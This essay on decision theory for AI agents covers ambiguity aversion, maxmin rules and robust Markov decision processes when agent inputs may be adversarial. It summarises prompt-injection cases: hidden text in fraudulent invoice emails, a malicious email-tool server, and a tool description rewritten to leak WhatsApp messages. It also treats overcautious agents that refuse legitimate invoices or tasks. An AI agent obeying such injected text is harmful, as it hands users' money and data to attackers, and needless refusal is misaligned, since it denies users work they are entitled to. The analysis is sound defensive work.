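# Should AI agents be ambiguity-averse when their inputs may be adversarially constructed?

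## What a deployed agent reads, and how it can choose without known probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are known over options whose probabilities are not. Economists have studied it in people since the early 1960s, often with bets on colored balls. Whether to be ambiguity-averse is now also a question for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and read emails, web pages and data written by strangers. Some of those strangers are attackers, but an agent can rarely tell how many or which ones, so it has to decide how much to rely on a document without knowing the probability that someone wrote it to deceive. Should the agent be extra cautious in response, and if so, should that caution change how it weighs its options or limit what it may do?

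### Agents and their untrusted inputs

An agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as an email account, a browser or a payment system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, gives a five-part working definition. The system takes a high-level goal from a person, splits it into smaller tasks by itself, carries them out through tools or other programs, revises its plan based on the results, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. Under this definition, people also check on the system much less often than it acts. An agent may therefore send a payment by mistake before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's reader has a chance to catch an error before anything happens.

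Much of an agent's work involves reading text from outside, such as the bills it has to pay. Whatever it reads enters the same context (the text that the model processes at one time) as the instructions from its user and its developer. Syed and colleagues write that current language models do not reliably separate the two, so an agent can treat a sentence in a supplier's email as an instruction. Attackers can exploit this through the text itself, the agent's tools, or its stored data.

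Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, to redirect what the agent does. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders billed companies about $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity firm. They posed as the target's own founders or chief executive and pressed financial controllers with a discount that was about to expire. The emails also contained text that was invisible to human readers and aimed at any AI agent that might summarize the email or act on it. Websites can carry such text too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden instructions meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

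Attackers can also deceive an agent through its tools. An agent learns what a tool does from a written description and what happened from the tool's output, and whoever controls the tool can falsify both. The program postmark-mcp let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi Security, the firm that exposed it, fifteen versions worked flawlessly and developers recommended it to their teams. The next version, released on September 17, 2025, also sent its author a copy of every email, so agents that called it were relying on a description that was no longer true. The Hacker News (2025) relayed a claim that postmark-mcp was the first malicious server found in real use for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools.

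A tool's false description can do harm even if the agent never calls that tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool that advertised a "random fact of the day" later changed its own description, and the new wording led the agent to pass on the user's WhatsApp messages through a different, legitimate tool that the user had already approved.

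Data poisoning means planting examples in the data that a model is trained on or retrieves from. For an agent, that data can include its own memory, meaning the notes it keeps between sessions. The clearest recent case comes from research rather than crime. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four teams of researchers broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory. Poisoning can also have a delayed effect, since text that an agent stores on Monday may influence a payment on Friday, when none of its current inputs look suspicious.

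These cases suggest why an agent's designer would find it hard to estimate the chance of an attack from past frequencies, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire. Attackers, unlike fires, respond to defenses. The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp were harmless, but that record gave no indication of when its author would release a harmful one. Poisoned memory is worse in one respect, because it corrupts the record the agent would use for its estimate. The frequencies also change quickly. SmarterArticles cites figures from Check Point Research, a security group, whose detections of prompt injection in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed.

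### Risk and ambiguity

Decision theorists call a choice risky when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, and ambiguous when the chooser cannot settle on one set of probabilities for the outcomes. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921, but it was not obvious at first that it should affect anyone's decisions. Someone who has no idea whether a ball is red or black could call the chances equal and bet accordingly, and Knight himself thought that in practice people would have to do this.

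In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in which most people do something else. Imagine two urns, one known and one unknown. The known urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also holds 100 balls, all red or black, but you don't know the proportion. You draw one ball and win $100 if it has the color you bet on.

Most people do not care which color they bet on within either urn, but they do care which urn they draw from. Most would rather draw from the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times. Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but later experiments found the same tendency, as Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey of the field.

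The common answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to maximize expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by a single set of probabilities. If $u(a,s)$ is the value of taking action $a$ when the world turns out to be in state $s$, and $p(s)$ is the probability of that state, then

$$EU_p(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s).$$

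If winning the $100 counts as 1 and losing as 0, the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning it. Let $r_K$ and $r_U$ be the probabilities of red in the known and unknown urns. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers the known urn for red must believe that $r_K > r_U$. Preferring the known urn for black as well requires $1 - r_K > 1 - r_U$, which is the same as $r_K < r_U$. Both inequalities cannot hold, so the two preferences together violate expected utility theory whatever single probability the person assigns to red in the unknown urn.

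Ellsberg reported that a number of sophisticated people kept these answers after he had shown them the conflict, which he took as evidence that the answers were not mistakes. He said these people included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the answers violate.

A chooser who works with a set of probabilities can give the common answers consistently. The set is called the uncertainty set, here $C$, and the maxmin rule is to choose the action whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest:

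$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in C} \; EU_p(a).$$

Suppose you think the unknown urn's share of black balls is between 30% and 70%, a range Hill uses. A bet on either color from that urn is then worth 0.3 in the worst case. A bet on either color from the known urn is worth 0.5, so you choose the known urn for both colors. The rule avoids the contradiction because it evaluates the two bets on the unknown urn with different probabilities, assuming 30% black when you bet on black and 70% black when you bet on red. Its defenders justify this with weaker axioms than Savage's.

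The maxmin rule ranks options by their worst expected utility, not their worst possible payoff. Ellsberg pointed out that a rule based only on the worst payoff could not explain the common answers, since every one of the bets can pay nothing. The ranking also depends heavily on the width of the set of probabilities. If the set includes every proportion from 0% to 100%, a bet on the unknown urn has a lowest expected utility of zero, and the rule ranks it below a bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill calls such caution extreme, though he adds that nobody is obliged to use so wide a set. The problem he sees is that a narrower set may reflect either better information or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and the maxmin rule cannot separate the two. Somebody has to pick the width for an AI agent, and it will be hard to tell afterwards how much of that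 choice was based on evidence.

Unlike the urn in the experiment, an attacker cares about the outcome of the bet. Ellsberg noted that a suspicious subject could ask whether the experimenter had rigged the urn, how he would have done it, and what other bets he was going to offer. Ellsberg also listed "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" among the things likely to appear ambiguous. These observations can support arguments for or against ambiguity aversion. A chooser with good answers to the subject's questions could use them to estimate probabilities and maximize expected utility. But Ellsberg expected reasonable people to depart from expected utility theory when they had little confidence in their answers.

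### An invoice with new bank details

We can compare the rules using the example of an agent that handles a company's supplier bills. An invoice arrives in the name of a regular supplier, for a plausible amount, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent can pay it, decline to pay it, or first verify the change by calling the supplier at a phone number the company already had on file. Let $q$ be the probability that the invoice is a forgery.

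| Action | Score if genuine | Score if forged | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +10 | −990 | 10 − 1000q |
| Verify | +8 | −2 | 8 − 10q |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary. The phone call reduces the payoff by 2 whatever the result, and in this example it always exposes a forgery. Paying and verifying are equally good when 10 − 1000q = 8 − 10q, which gives q = 2/990, or about 0.2%. Verifying and declining are equally good when 8 = 10q, which gives q = 80%. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore pays when the probability of forgery is below about 0.2%, verifies when it is between about 0.2% and 80%, and declines when it is higher.

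Underestimating $q$ can do much more harm than overestimating it. If the true probability is 0.1%, paying is worth 9 and verifying 7.99, so an agent that verifies needlessly gives up about one point. If the true probability is 10%, paying is worth −90 and verifying 7, so an agent that pays because it thought the risk negligible is 97 points worse off on average. Verifying is the best action over most of the range because it lowers the payoff only slightly and, in this example, never fails. Without the phone call, the agent would have to switch directly from paying to declining at 1%, and a good estimate of $q$ would be worth far more. Even with the call available, the estimate matters near the lower threshold. A fivefold rise in forgeries, matching the rise in Check Point's detections, would take $q$ from 0.1% to 0.5% and change the best action from paying to verifying.

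Suppose the agent has only a range for $q$. None of the three expected values increases as $q$ rises, so the worst probability in the range is always the highest one, and the maxmin rule picks the action with the highest expected utility at that probability. With a range of 1% to 30%, the agent verifies under both rules, wherever in the range its best estimate falls. The rules can disagree when the range crosses a threshold. An agent whose best estimate is 0.1%, but which cannot rule out 2%, pays under expected utility and verifies under maxmin. An agent whose range is 0% to 100% declines under maxmin, so it also declines every genuine invoice with new bank details.

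### Four positions

There are four main answers to the question of how an agent should choose when an attacker may have written its inputs:

- The agent should plan against the worst case, using the maxmin rule or another robust rule (any rule that optimizes against the worst case in a stated set).
- The agent should maximize expected utility, with a model of the attacker that supplies the missing probability and takes account of how attackers respond to the agent's own policy.
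- The agent should follow a rule between the two, for instance one that gives the worst case only partial weight, or minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest.
- The agent's permissions should carry the caution, so that, in the principle of Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, an agent that has read untrusted input cannot be made by that input to take a consequential action.

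People who hold these positions disagree partly about what rationality requires, which no measurement will settle, but much of the practical disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is how often attacks on agents succeed. A forged invoice causes the 990-point loss only if it gets past the agent, and if the success rate stayed stable long enough to measure, some of the ambiguity would become risk again. The second is how much is lost through overcaution. In the example, a needless phone call loses 2 points on a genuine invoice and a needless refusal loses 10, and a count of the attacks an agent has stopped leaves out these losses. The third is whether attackers can exploit caution itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include denial of service, making a system unavailable to its users, among the aims of prompt injection. An attacker with that aim may only need to make genuine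 invoices look suspicious enough that the agent stops paying them.

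## The case for planning against the worst case

Supporters of the maxmin rule can offer two reasons to build it into an AI agent. First, the rule follows from a short list of conditions on preferences, most of which expected utility theory shares. Second, an agent that reads strangers' email may face someone who is trying to bring about its worst case. The second reason matters more for AI agents, but its strength depends on what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The rule also fits the answers most people give about Ellsberg's urns, but that alone is no reason to build it into an agent.

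### The axioms behind the maxmin rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give axioms under which a person's preferences follow the maxmin rule. They call the options acts. An act has a result in each state of the world, and that result may be a lottery with known probabilities. For example, paying the invoice is an act with one result if the invoice is genuine and another if it is forged. A half-and-half mixture of two acts gives, in each state, a fair coin toss between their results.

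Four of the six axioms are standard. They require that the chooser can rank all acts consistently, that the ranking has no sudden jumps as probabilities change, that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and that the chooser prefers at least one act to another. The other two set the maxmin rule apart.

Certainty independence is a weaker version of an axiom behind expected utility. The stronger version, called independence, concerns someone who prefers act $f$ to act $g$. If we mix both with a third act $h$ in the same proportions, this person must still prefer the mixture containing $f$. Certainty independence requires this only when $h$ has the same result in every state:

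$$f \succ g \iff \alpha f + (1-\alpha)h \succ \alpha g + (1-\alpha)h \quad \text{for every constant } h \text{ and } 0<\alpha<1.$$

The reason for weakening the axiom is hedging. In the unknown urn, which has 30% to 70% black balls, a bet on either color is worth 0.3 at worst, so someone who follows the maxmin rule prefers a sure 0.4 to a bet on red. Suppose each option is then mixed, half and half, with a bet on black. The mixture of red and black bets wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so it is worth 0.5. The sure 0.4 mixed with the black bet is worth only 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 in the worst case. The preference reverses because the black bet cancels the ambiguity of the red bet but adds ambiguity to the sure amount. Independence rules out this reversal, but certainty independence allows it because the black bet is not constant.

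Uncertainty aversion requires that someone who is indifferent between two acts finds any mixture of them at least as good as either:

$$f \sim g \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha f + (1-\alpha) g \succsim f.$$

Someone indifferent between betting on red and betting on black may therefore pay to let a coin decide, but will never pay to avoid the coin flip. Expected utility maximizers also satisfy this axiom, because for them the coin flip is exactly as good as either bet.

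Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions such that

$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\,dP \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\,dP.$$

With finitely many states, the integral is the weighted sum used earlier for expected utility. The preferences determine the set $C$ uniquely and determine $u$ up to the choice of a zero point and a unit.

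The theorem shows that anyone who accepts the axioms has to choose as if by the maxmin rule. But the axioms don't determine which set of probabilities an agent should use. A set containing a single probability satisfies every axiom, and so does a set containing all of them, so a designer can't use the axioms to decide whether the agent should allow for a 5% chance of forgery or a 100% chance. Uncertainty aversion may also be the wrong requirement to place on everyone. Hill notes that if the balls can have ten colors instead of two, people tend to bet on the unknown urn. If that preference is reasonable, a rule that can never favor ambiguity excludes some reasonable choices.

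### Giving the worst case limited weight

In the invoice example, the agent's choice depends heavily on the range it allows for the probability of forgery $q$. If the range is 0% to 100%, the agent declines every invoice with new bank details. If it is only 0% to 5%, the agent verifies them instead, because verifying is worth 7.5 in the worst case and paying is worth −40.

A designer may find it more natural to start from a best estimate and ask how far it could be wrong. Contamination is an uncertainty set of this kind. A share $\varepsilon$ of cases may follow any distribution $r$, and the rest follow a known distribution $p_0$:

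$$C_\varepsilon = \{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\, r \;:\; r \text{ is any distribution}\}.$$

To find an action's lowest expected utility over this set, note that the part from $p_0$ is the same whatever $r$ is. The worst $r$ puts all its weight on the state where the action does worst. Therefore

$$\min_{p \in C_\varepsilon} EU_p(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,EU_{p_0}(a) + \varepsilon \min_s u(a,s).$$

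Suppose past records suggest that 0.1% of such invoices are forgeries, and the designer adds 1% contamination. The value of paying then falls from 9 to 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 990 = −0.99, while the value of verifying falls only from 7.99 to 0.99 × 7.99 − 0.01 × 2 = 7.89, so the agent verifies.

| What the agent allows for | Pay | Verify | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any $q$ from 0% to 100% | −990 | −2 | 0 | Decline |
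| $q$ from 0% to 5% | −40 | 7.5 | 0 | Verify |
| Base rate 0.1%, contamination 1% | −0.99 | 7.89 | 0 | Verify |

In this example, contamination has the same effect as raising the estimate of $q$ to about 1.1%. An expected utility maximizer with that estimate would get the same scores and make the same choice. The exact value of $\varepsilon$ hardly matters, since the agent verifies for any value between about 0.1% and 80%. But if the agent can't verify by phone, it switches from paying to declining once $\varepsilon$ passes about 0.9%, and few designers could say with confidence whether the right value is above or below that.

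The size of the worst outcome matters as much as its weight. If the company could recover most of a stolen payment, so that paying a forged invoice scored −90 instead of −990, the agent with 1% contamination would pay. Paying would be worth 8.90, while verifying would still be worth 7.89.

### An opponent in place of nature

Abraham Wald developed worst-case choice in the 1940s for statisticians who do not know which process produced their data. His rule is to pick the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, he used theorems about zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses, to prove that such procedures exist under weak conditions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* describes a game between nature and the statistician in which nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Gilboa and Schmeidler point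 out that their axioms lead to Wald's rule if $C$ is the set of distributions the statistician considers possible.

The standard objection to worst-case planning is that nature is not an opponent. Van Dantzig's *Playing Against Nature* (1951) found the game useful for thinking about rational behavior, but still called nature "a fictitious opponent". An example from Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* shows how treating nature as an opponent can be expensive. The owner of a large public facility can choose among five levels of protection from natural disasters. Going without protection costs nothing upfront but allows up to $16 million of damage. The highest level costs $12 million and prevents all damage. Wald's rule selects the highest level because the worst-case total for each of the other options is between $13 million and $16 million. Yet in four of the five disaster scenarios, all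 the other options have a lower total cost.

If the five scenarios were equally likely, the second-lowest level of protection would cost $6 million on average, half as much as the project Wald's rule selects. Weak walls do not make storms worse, so the owner should ask how often each kind of storm comes. Sniedovich suggests that the extra cost can be seen as an insurance premium, but a sensible buyer still compares the premium with the chance of a claim.

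If the storms are replaced by a saboteur who inspects the walls before choosing the scenario, he will always pick the most damaging one. The owner then loses $16 million with no protection, between $13 million and $15 million with the intermediate levels, and $12 million with the highest level. Wald's rule gives the right answer here, and the average over the five scenarios is irrelevant because the saboteur doesn't choose at random.

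The central argument for worst-case planning by AI agents is that an agent that reads email has real enemies. The senders in the October 2026 invoice campaign, for instance, wrote their emails to influence both people and AI agents. The usual complaint against Wald's rule, that it treats an indifferent world as an enemy, is therefore weaker for such an agent.

### The minimax theorem

Against an opponent, it may seem important who has to commit first. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a zero-sum game it makes no difference, provided that both players can randomize. Let the agent choose each action $a$ with probability $\sigma(a)$, and let the opponent choose any distribution $p$ from the closed, convex set $C$. With finitely many actions and states, the theorem gives

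$$\max_{\sigma}\; \min_{p \in C} \sum_a \sigma(a)\,EU_p(a) \;=\; \min_{p \in C}\; \max_a EU_p(a).$$

On the left, the agent announces its plan and the opponent responds with the distribution that hurts it most. On the right, the opponent announces a distribution and the agent responds with its best action. The distribution that achieves the minimum on the right is the least favorable prior, the belief under which the agent's best action does as badly as possible.

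An agent's best worst-case plan is also a best response to the least favorable prior. In the invoice example, where $q$ is between 0% and 5%, the least favorable prior is 5%. Verifying is the best action at that probability, and its value of 7.5 is also the most the agent can guarantee. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes more generally that someone who uses Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

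Worst-case planners and expected utility maximizers may therefore agree about what to do when the opponent is real, but they disagree about where the probability should come from. Worst-case planners calculate it from the payoffs and the limits of the set, while expected utility maximizers estimate it from evidence about attackers. The calculation is attractive when that evidence is poor, because it doesn't require a forecast of what a clever opponent will do.

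### A leaked credential

The role of randomization is clearer when the agent can err in two opposite directions. Suppose an agent manages a company's cloud accounts and receives an email warning that a credential, such as the key one program uses to log in to another, has leaked. The agent can revoke the credential, ignore the warning, or limit what the credential can do. Revoking the credential shuts down a working service if the warning is forged, while ignoring the warning leaves a thief with access if it is genuine.

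| Action | Score if genuine | Score if forged |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke | 0 | −100 |
| Ignore | −100 | 0 |
| Limit | −60 | −60 |

Let $z$ be the probability that the warning is forged. Revoking is worth $-100z$ and ignoring is worth $-100(1-z)$. At $z$ = 50% both are worth −50, and at any other probability the better one is worth more than that. Limiting is always worth −60, so an expected utility maximizer choosing among these three actions never limits, whatever its estimate of $z$.

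Under the maxmin rule, limiting can be the best choice. If $z$ can be anything, revoking and ignoring are each worth −100 in the worst case. Limiting is best only if the range for $z$ extends below 40% and above 60%. If the range is 45% to 55%, revoking and ignoring are each worth −55 at worst, so the agent should do one of them instead.

But the agent has a fourth plan, which is to flip a fair coin, revoking on heads and ignoring on tails. Whether the warning is genuine or forged, the agent then scores 0 half the time and −100 half the time. Its expected score is −50 in both states, 10 points better than limiting. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made this argument against Ellsberg in 1961. It relies on one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's own axioms, that an act that is better in every state cannot rank lower. Flipping a coin gives no such protection in the invoice example, where both paying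 and verifying do worse if the invoice is forged.

The least favorable prior gives the warning a 50% chance of being genuine. An expected utility maximizer with that belief is indifferent between revoking, ignoring and flipping the coin, and might break the tie by always revoking. An attacker who noticed this would send only forged warnings, and the agent would score −100 each time. The agent needs the coin because an attacker could exploit a fixed choice.

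### Who moves last

The coin works only if the attacker cannot foresee how it lands. Suppose an attacker can predict the flip and can either forge a warning or steal the credential. When the agent is about to revoke, the attacker forges. When the agent is about to ignore, the attacker steals the credential and lets the genuine warning arrive. The coin plan now scores −100 either way, and limiting is best again. In symbols, the minimum moves inside the sum:

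$$\max_\sigma \sum_a \sigma(a) \min_{p \in C} EU_p(a) = \max_a \min_{p\in C} EU_p(a) = -60.$$

If the attacker guesses the flip correctly with probability $k$, the coin plan has an expected value of $-100k$, so it beats limiting when $k$ is below 0.6.

The agent can easily hide a single coin flip by drawing a secure random number after the email arrives, but this is harder against an attacker who keeps writing. If the agent flips again for every warning about the same credential, five forged warnings have a 97% chance of producing at least one revocation. If it flips once and keeps the result, its first response may reveal that result to the attacker. When an attacker can write repeatedly, the agent may therefore be better off with a cautious action that does not rely on secrecy.

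Economists have reached similar conclusions about timing. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the classic framework, which Gilboa and Schmeidler also use, settles the uncertain state first and draws the lottery afterward. This order makes no difference to an expected utility maximizer, but it rules out some plausible ambiguity-averse choices. In Ke and Zhang's model (*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2020), part of the uncertainty is settled before the person acts and the rest afterward, and randomizing may remove only part of the ambiguity. The warning email involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether the credential has leaked is settled by the time the agent reads the email, but what the attacker does next can depend on the agent's response.

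The agent must also act on the result of the coin flip. Once the coin shows heads, an agent that applies the maxmin rule afresh finds that revoking scores −100 at worst and limiting scores −60 at worst, so it drops the plan. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe a person who would want to keep flipping for this reason. Bade (2016) shows that people who carry out any plan that was optimal beforehand behave just like expected utility maximizers. A developer can program an agent to obey the coin, but tasks with many steps raise further problems about when to stick to a plan.

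Kuzmics and colleagues also tested how people respond to Raiffa's argument. Participants could bet on a white ball, with a 49% chance of winning, or on green or yellow from an urn whose proportions they did not know. Some could also let a coin choose between green and yellow, which wins 50% of the time. Among participants who had the coin option, 37% bet on white if they had seen no explanation, compared with 23% of those who had watched two short videos. One video explained how the coin toss works as a hedge, and the other pointed out that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Among participants without the coin option, 45% bet on white if they had seen no videos, compared with 58% of those who had watched both.

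The researchers conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to people on reflection when they have no reliable way to randomize. The evidence is modest. Each group had 44 to 60 people, and without the coin option, the video explaining the hedge reduced bets on white to 27% when participants saw it alone. Still, the results suggest that many people give up the cautious option when offered a coin flip they cannot take back.

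### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The comparison with the saboteur assumes that the sender's interests are opposed to the agent's. This is roughly true of a forger whose invoice the agent pays, since the company loses what the forger gains, but not of most people who write to the agent. A supplier with a new bank wants the agent to make the right decision, and even a forger who wants money has no reason to choose the input that does the company the most damage. Contamination suits an inbox better than a range of 0% to 100% because it assumes that only a share $\varepsilon$ of messages come from an opponent and that the rest follow their ordinary frequencies.

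The worst-case guarantee still holds when the sender's interests are not opposed to the agent's. As long as $q$ stays below 5%, verifying is worth at least 7.5 whoever sends the invoices. But the agent has less reason to give up anything for that guarantee, because the sender is not looking for the worst case. The agent may do better by learning what such senders usually do.

The saboteur also inspected the walls before acting, whereas an attacker may not know the agent's policy and so may choose an input that the agent handles well. The hidden text in the October invoices was aimed at any agent that might read them, which suggests that the senders did not know which agents would. Still, an attacker can learn a policy by sending messages and watching the responses, and experiments with attackers who adapt to a defense give some idea of how well this works. It seems prudent to assume that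 the attacker will learn a policy that the agent uses for a long time, but not the result of a random draw that the agent hasn't made yet.

The hardest thing to determine is which inputs an attacker can really choose. Suppose 50 genuine suppliers tell a company about new bank details in a year. A single forgery raises $q$ to about 2%, well above the 0.2% at which verifying by phone becomes better than paying. Declining becomes best only when $q$ exceeds 80%, which takes more than 200 forgeries, or over four for every genuine message. One attacker making little effort can therefore justify a phone call, but not a blanket refusal. The share of forgeries can be higher within a narrow group of messages. If genuine suppliers almost never write from a new email address, most invoices from new addresses may be forgeries.

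Sniedovich notes that because the agent moves first, each action can have its own set of possible states. If a company is known to verify invoices by calling the phone number on file, an attacker has a reason to get a false number into the file. Suppose the designer adds this possibility, so that verifying a forged invoice could end in payment and a score of −992. With 1% contamination, verifying is now worth 0.99 × 7.99 − 0.01 × 992 = −2.01 and paying is still worth −0.99, so the worst-case planner declines all of these invoices, no matter how rarely the call would fail. An expected utility maximizer that put the chance of forgery at 1.1%, and thought the call would fail for one forgery in a hundred, would value verifying at 7.78 and keep calling.

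Adding a worse disaster can have the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker might already control the company's bank account, in which case every action scores −1,000. Each action now has the same worst outcome, so the contamination term no longer separates them. The agent ranks them by the base rate alone and pays the invoice without calling. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that if payoffs in some states are always lower than in all others, a chooser can ignore those states without violating John Milnor's axioms for the worst-case rule. A designer can therefore leave out disasters that the agent's choice cannot affect and keep the ones where a phone call would help.

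## Worst-case planning over many steps

Many tasks people give to agents take dozens of decisions. An agent that plans a trip may open twenty web pages, and what it does on one page affects which page it sees next. A worst-case planner needs assumptions about how much harm an attacker could do at any one step and whether the attacker could do it at every step. The second assumption can determine whether the agent attempts the task at all.

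### Markov decision processes and their robust version

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state $s$, such as having read 5 of 20 pages, and takes an action $a$. It then moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent can find the best one by working backward. If $V_{t+1}(s')$ is the most it can expect to earn from step $t+1$ onward, then

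$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation. It requires the transition probabilities, which designers usually have to estimate from data, and the best policy is often very sensitive to errors in the estimates. That was the motivation for Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a short version of work they published in full in 2005. Iyengar (2002; journal version 2005), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Both replace the single distribution for each state and action with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and the agent maximizes its worst-case value:

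$$V_t(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

For a task with one step, this robust Bellman equation is just the maxmin rule. For longer tasks, robust value iteration solves it as follows:

1. Give each possible final state its value.
2. Go back one step. For every state and action, find the distribution in the uncertainty set with the lowest expected value.
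3. In every state, choose the action for which this lowest value is highest, and record the value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you reach the start of the task.

If the task has no fixed end, the designer multiplies future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 for each step of delay. The designer can then start from any guess at the values and update it repeatedly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each update reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size.

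Robust value iteration adds only a search for the worst distribution to the ordinary version, and for several common kinds of uncertainty set this search takes little computation. In Iyengar's preliminary tests on random problems, the robust version took about twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000.

### A 20-step browsing task

Suppose a browsing task takes 20 steps and is worth 10 points if the agent finishes it safely. A compromise, in which a web page takes control of the agent, ends the task with a loss of 200 points. The designer doesn't know the chance of a compromise at each step but is confident it is at most 2%. The agent can quit at any time for 0 points.

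With one step left, continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 5.8 in the worst case. With two steps left it is worth 0.98 × 5.8 − 4 = 1.68, and with three it is worth −2.35. The agent would therefore quit whenever three or more steps remained, so it would refuse the 20-step task. If it had to continue to the end, it would have a $0.98^{20}$, or 66.8%, chance of surviving all 20 steps, and the task would be worth about −59.8. To accept the task, the agent would need a limit of about 0.24% per step instead of 2%.

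This result can change if the agent has a safer way to work. Suppose it can open a page in an isolated session, which removes the risk but subtracts 0.4 points. Under robust value iteration, the agent now chooses isolation at every step, because an unprotected step lowers the worst-case value by more than 4 points. Twenty isolated steps lose 8 points in total, so the task is worth 2 points and the agent accepts it.

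### Rectangularity

The calculation assumes that all 20 pages can carry the full 2% risk. This is an example of rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action never limits its choices at others. The name comes from geometry, because when two numbers can each take any value in their own range regardless of the other, the possible pairs fill a rectangle.

Grand-Clément distinguishes two versions. In the weaker one, the adversary chooses separately for each state but fixes its choice before the agent draws a random action, so the agent may do better by randomizing. In the stronger one, which the robust Bellman equation above uses, the adversary also chooses separately for each action, so randomizing gives the agent no advantage. In the leaked credential example, the weaker version corresponds to the attacker who could not foresee the coin flip, and the stronger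 version to the attacker who could.

Rectangularity can force an agent to ignore things it knows. Iyengar illustrates this with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, tells you whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is one third whatever the mix of blue and green. But a rectangular adversary can use one mix for the first announcement and a different mix for the second, as if there were two urns. If the number of blue balls could be anywhere from 0 to 60, the chance of red can then range from 1/9 to 1.

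An agent may also lose the benefit of experience. Suppose it downloads a file each day for ten days from one of two sites, and learns afterward whether the file was clean. If an attacker has permanently compromised one of the sites, the agent can choose at random on the first day and use the clean site from then on, which gives it 9.5 clean files on average. If the attacker can switch sites every day, past results are useless and the agent can guarantee only 5 on average. This example adapts one from Grand-Clément, who credits *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) with proving that the best policy may have to depend on the whole history when the uncertainty set can take any form.

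Planners accept these drawbacks because rectangularity makes the backward calculation possible. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the uncertainty set is rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

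The proof turns the puzzle of whether a traveler can visit every town on a map exactly once and return home into a planning problem. The agent earns a point each time it is at home, and the adversary chooses where the agent goes next. The adversary's choices are linked across towns because, for each town, the probabilities of entering it from all the towns must add up to 1. Under this constraint, the adversary does the most damage by sending the agent on a complete tour, if the map allows one. Calculating the worst-case value is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle, which is NP-hard. A rectangular adversary can minimize the agent's value in each town separately, so it doesn't need to plan across the whole map.

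### Limiting the number of hostile steps

Some uncertainty sets between these extremes are both realistic and manageable. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object that rectangular sets let everything go wrong at once, which rarely happens. They instead give the adversary a budget of at most $D$ steps at which it can choose any distribution in the uncertainty set. At all other steps, the process follows its normal probabilities.

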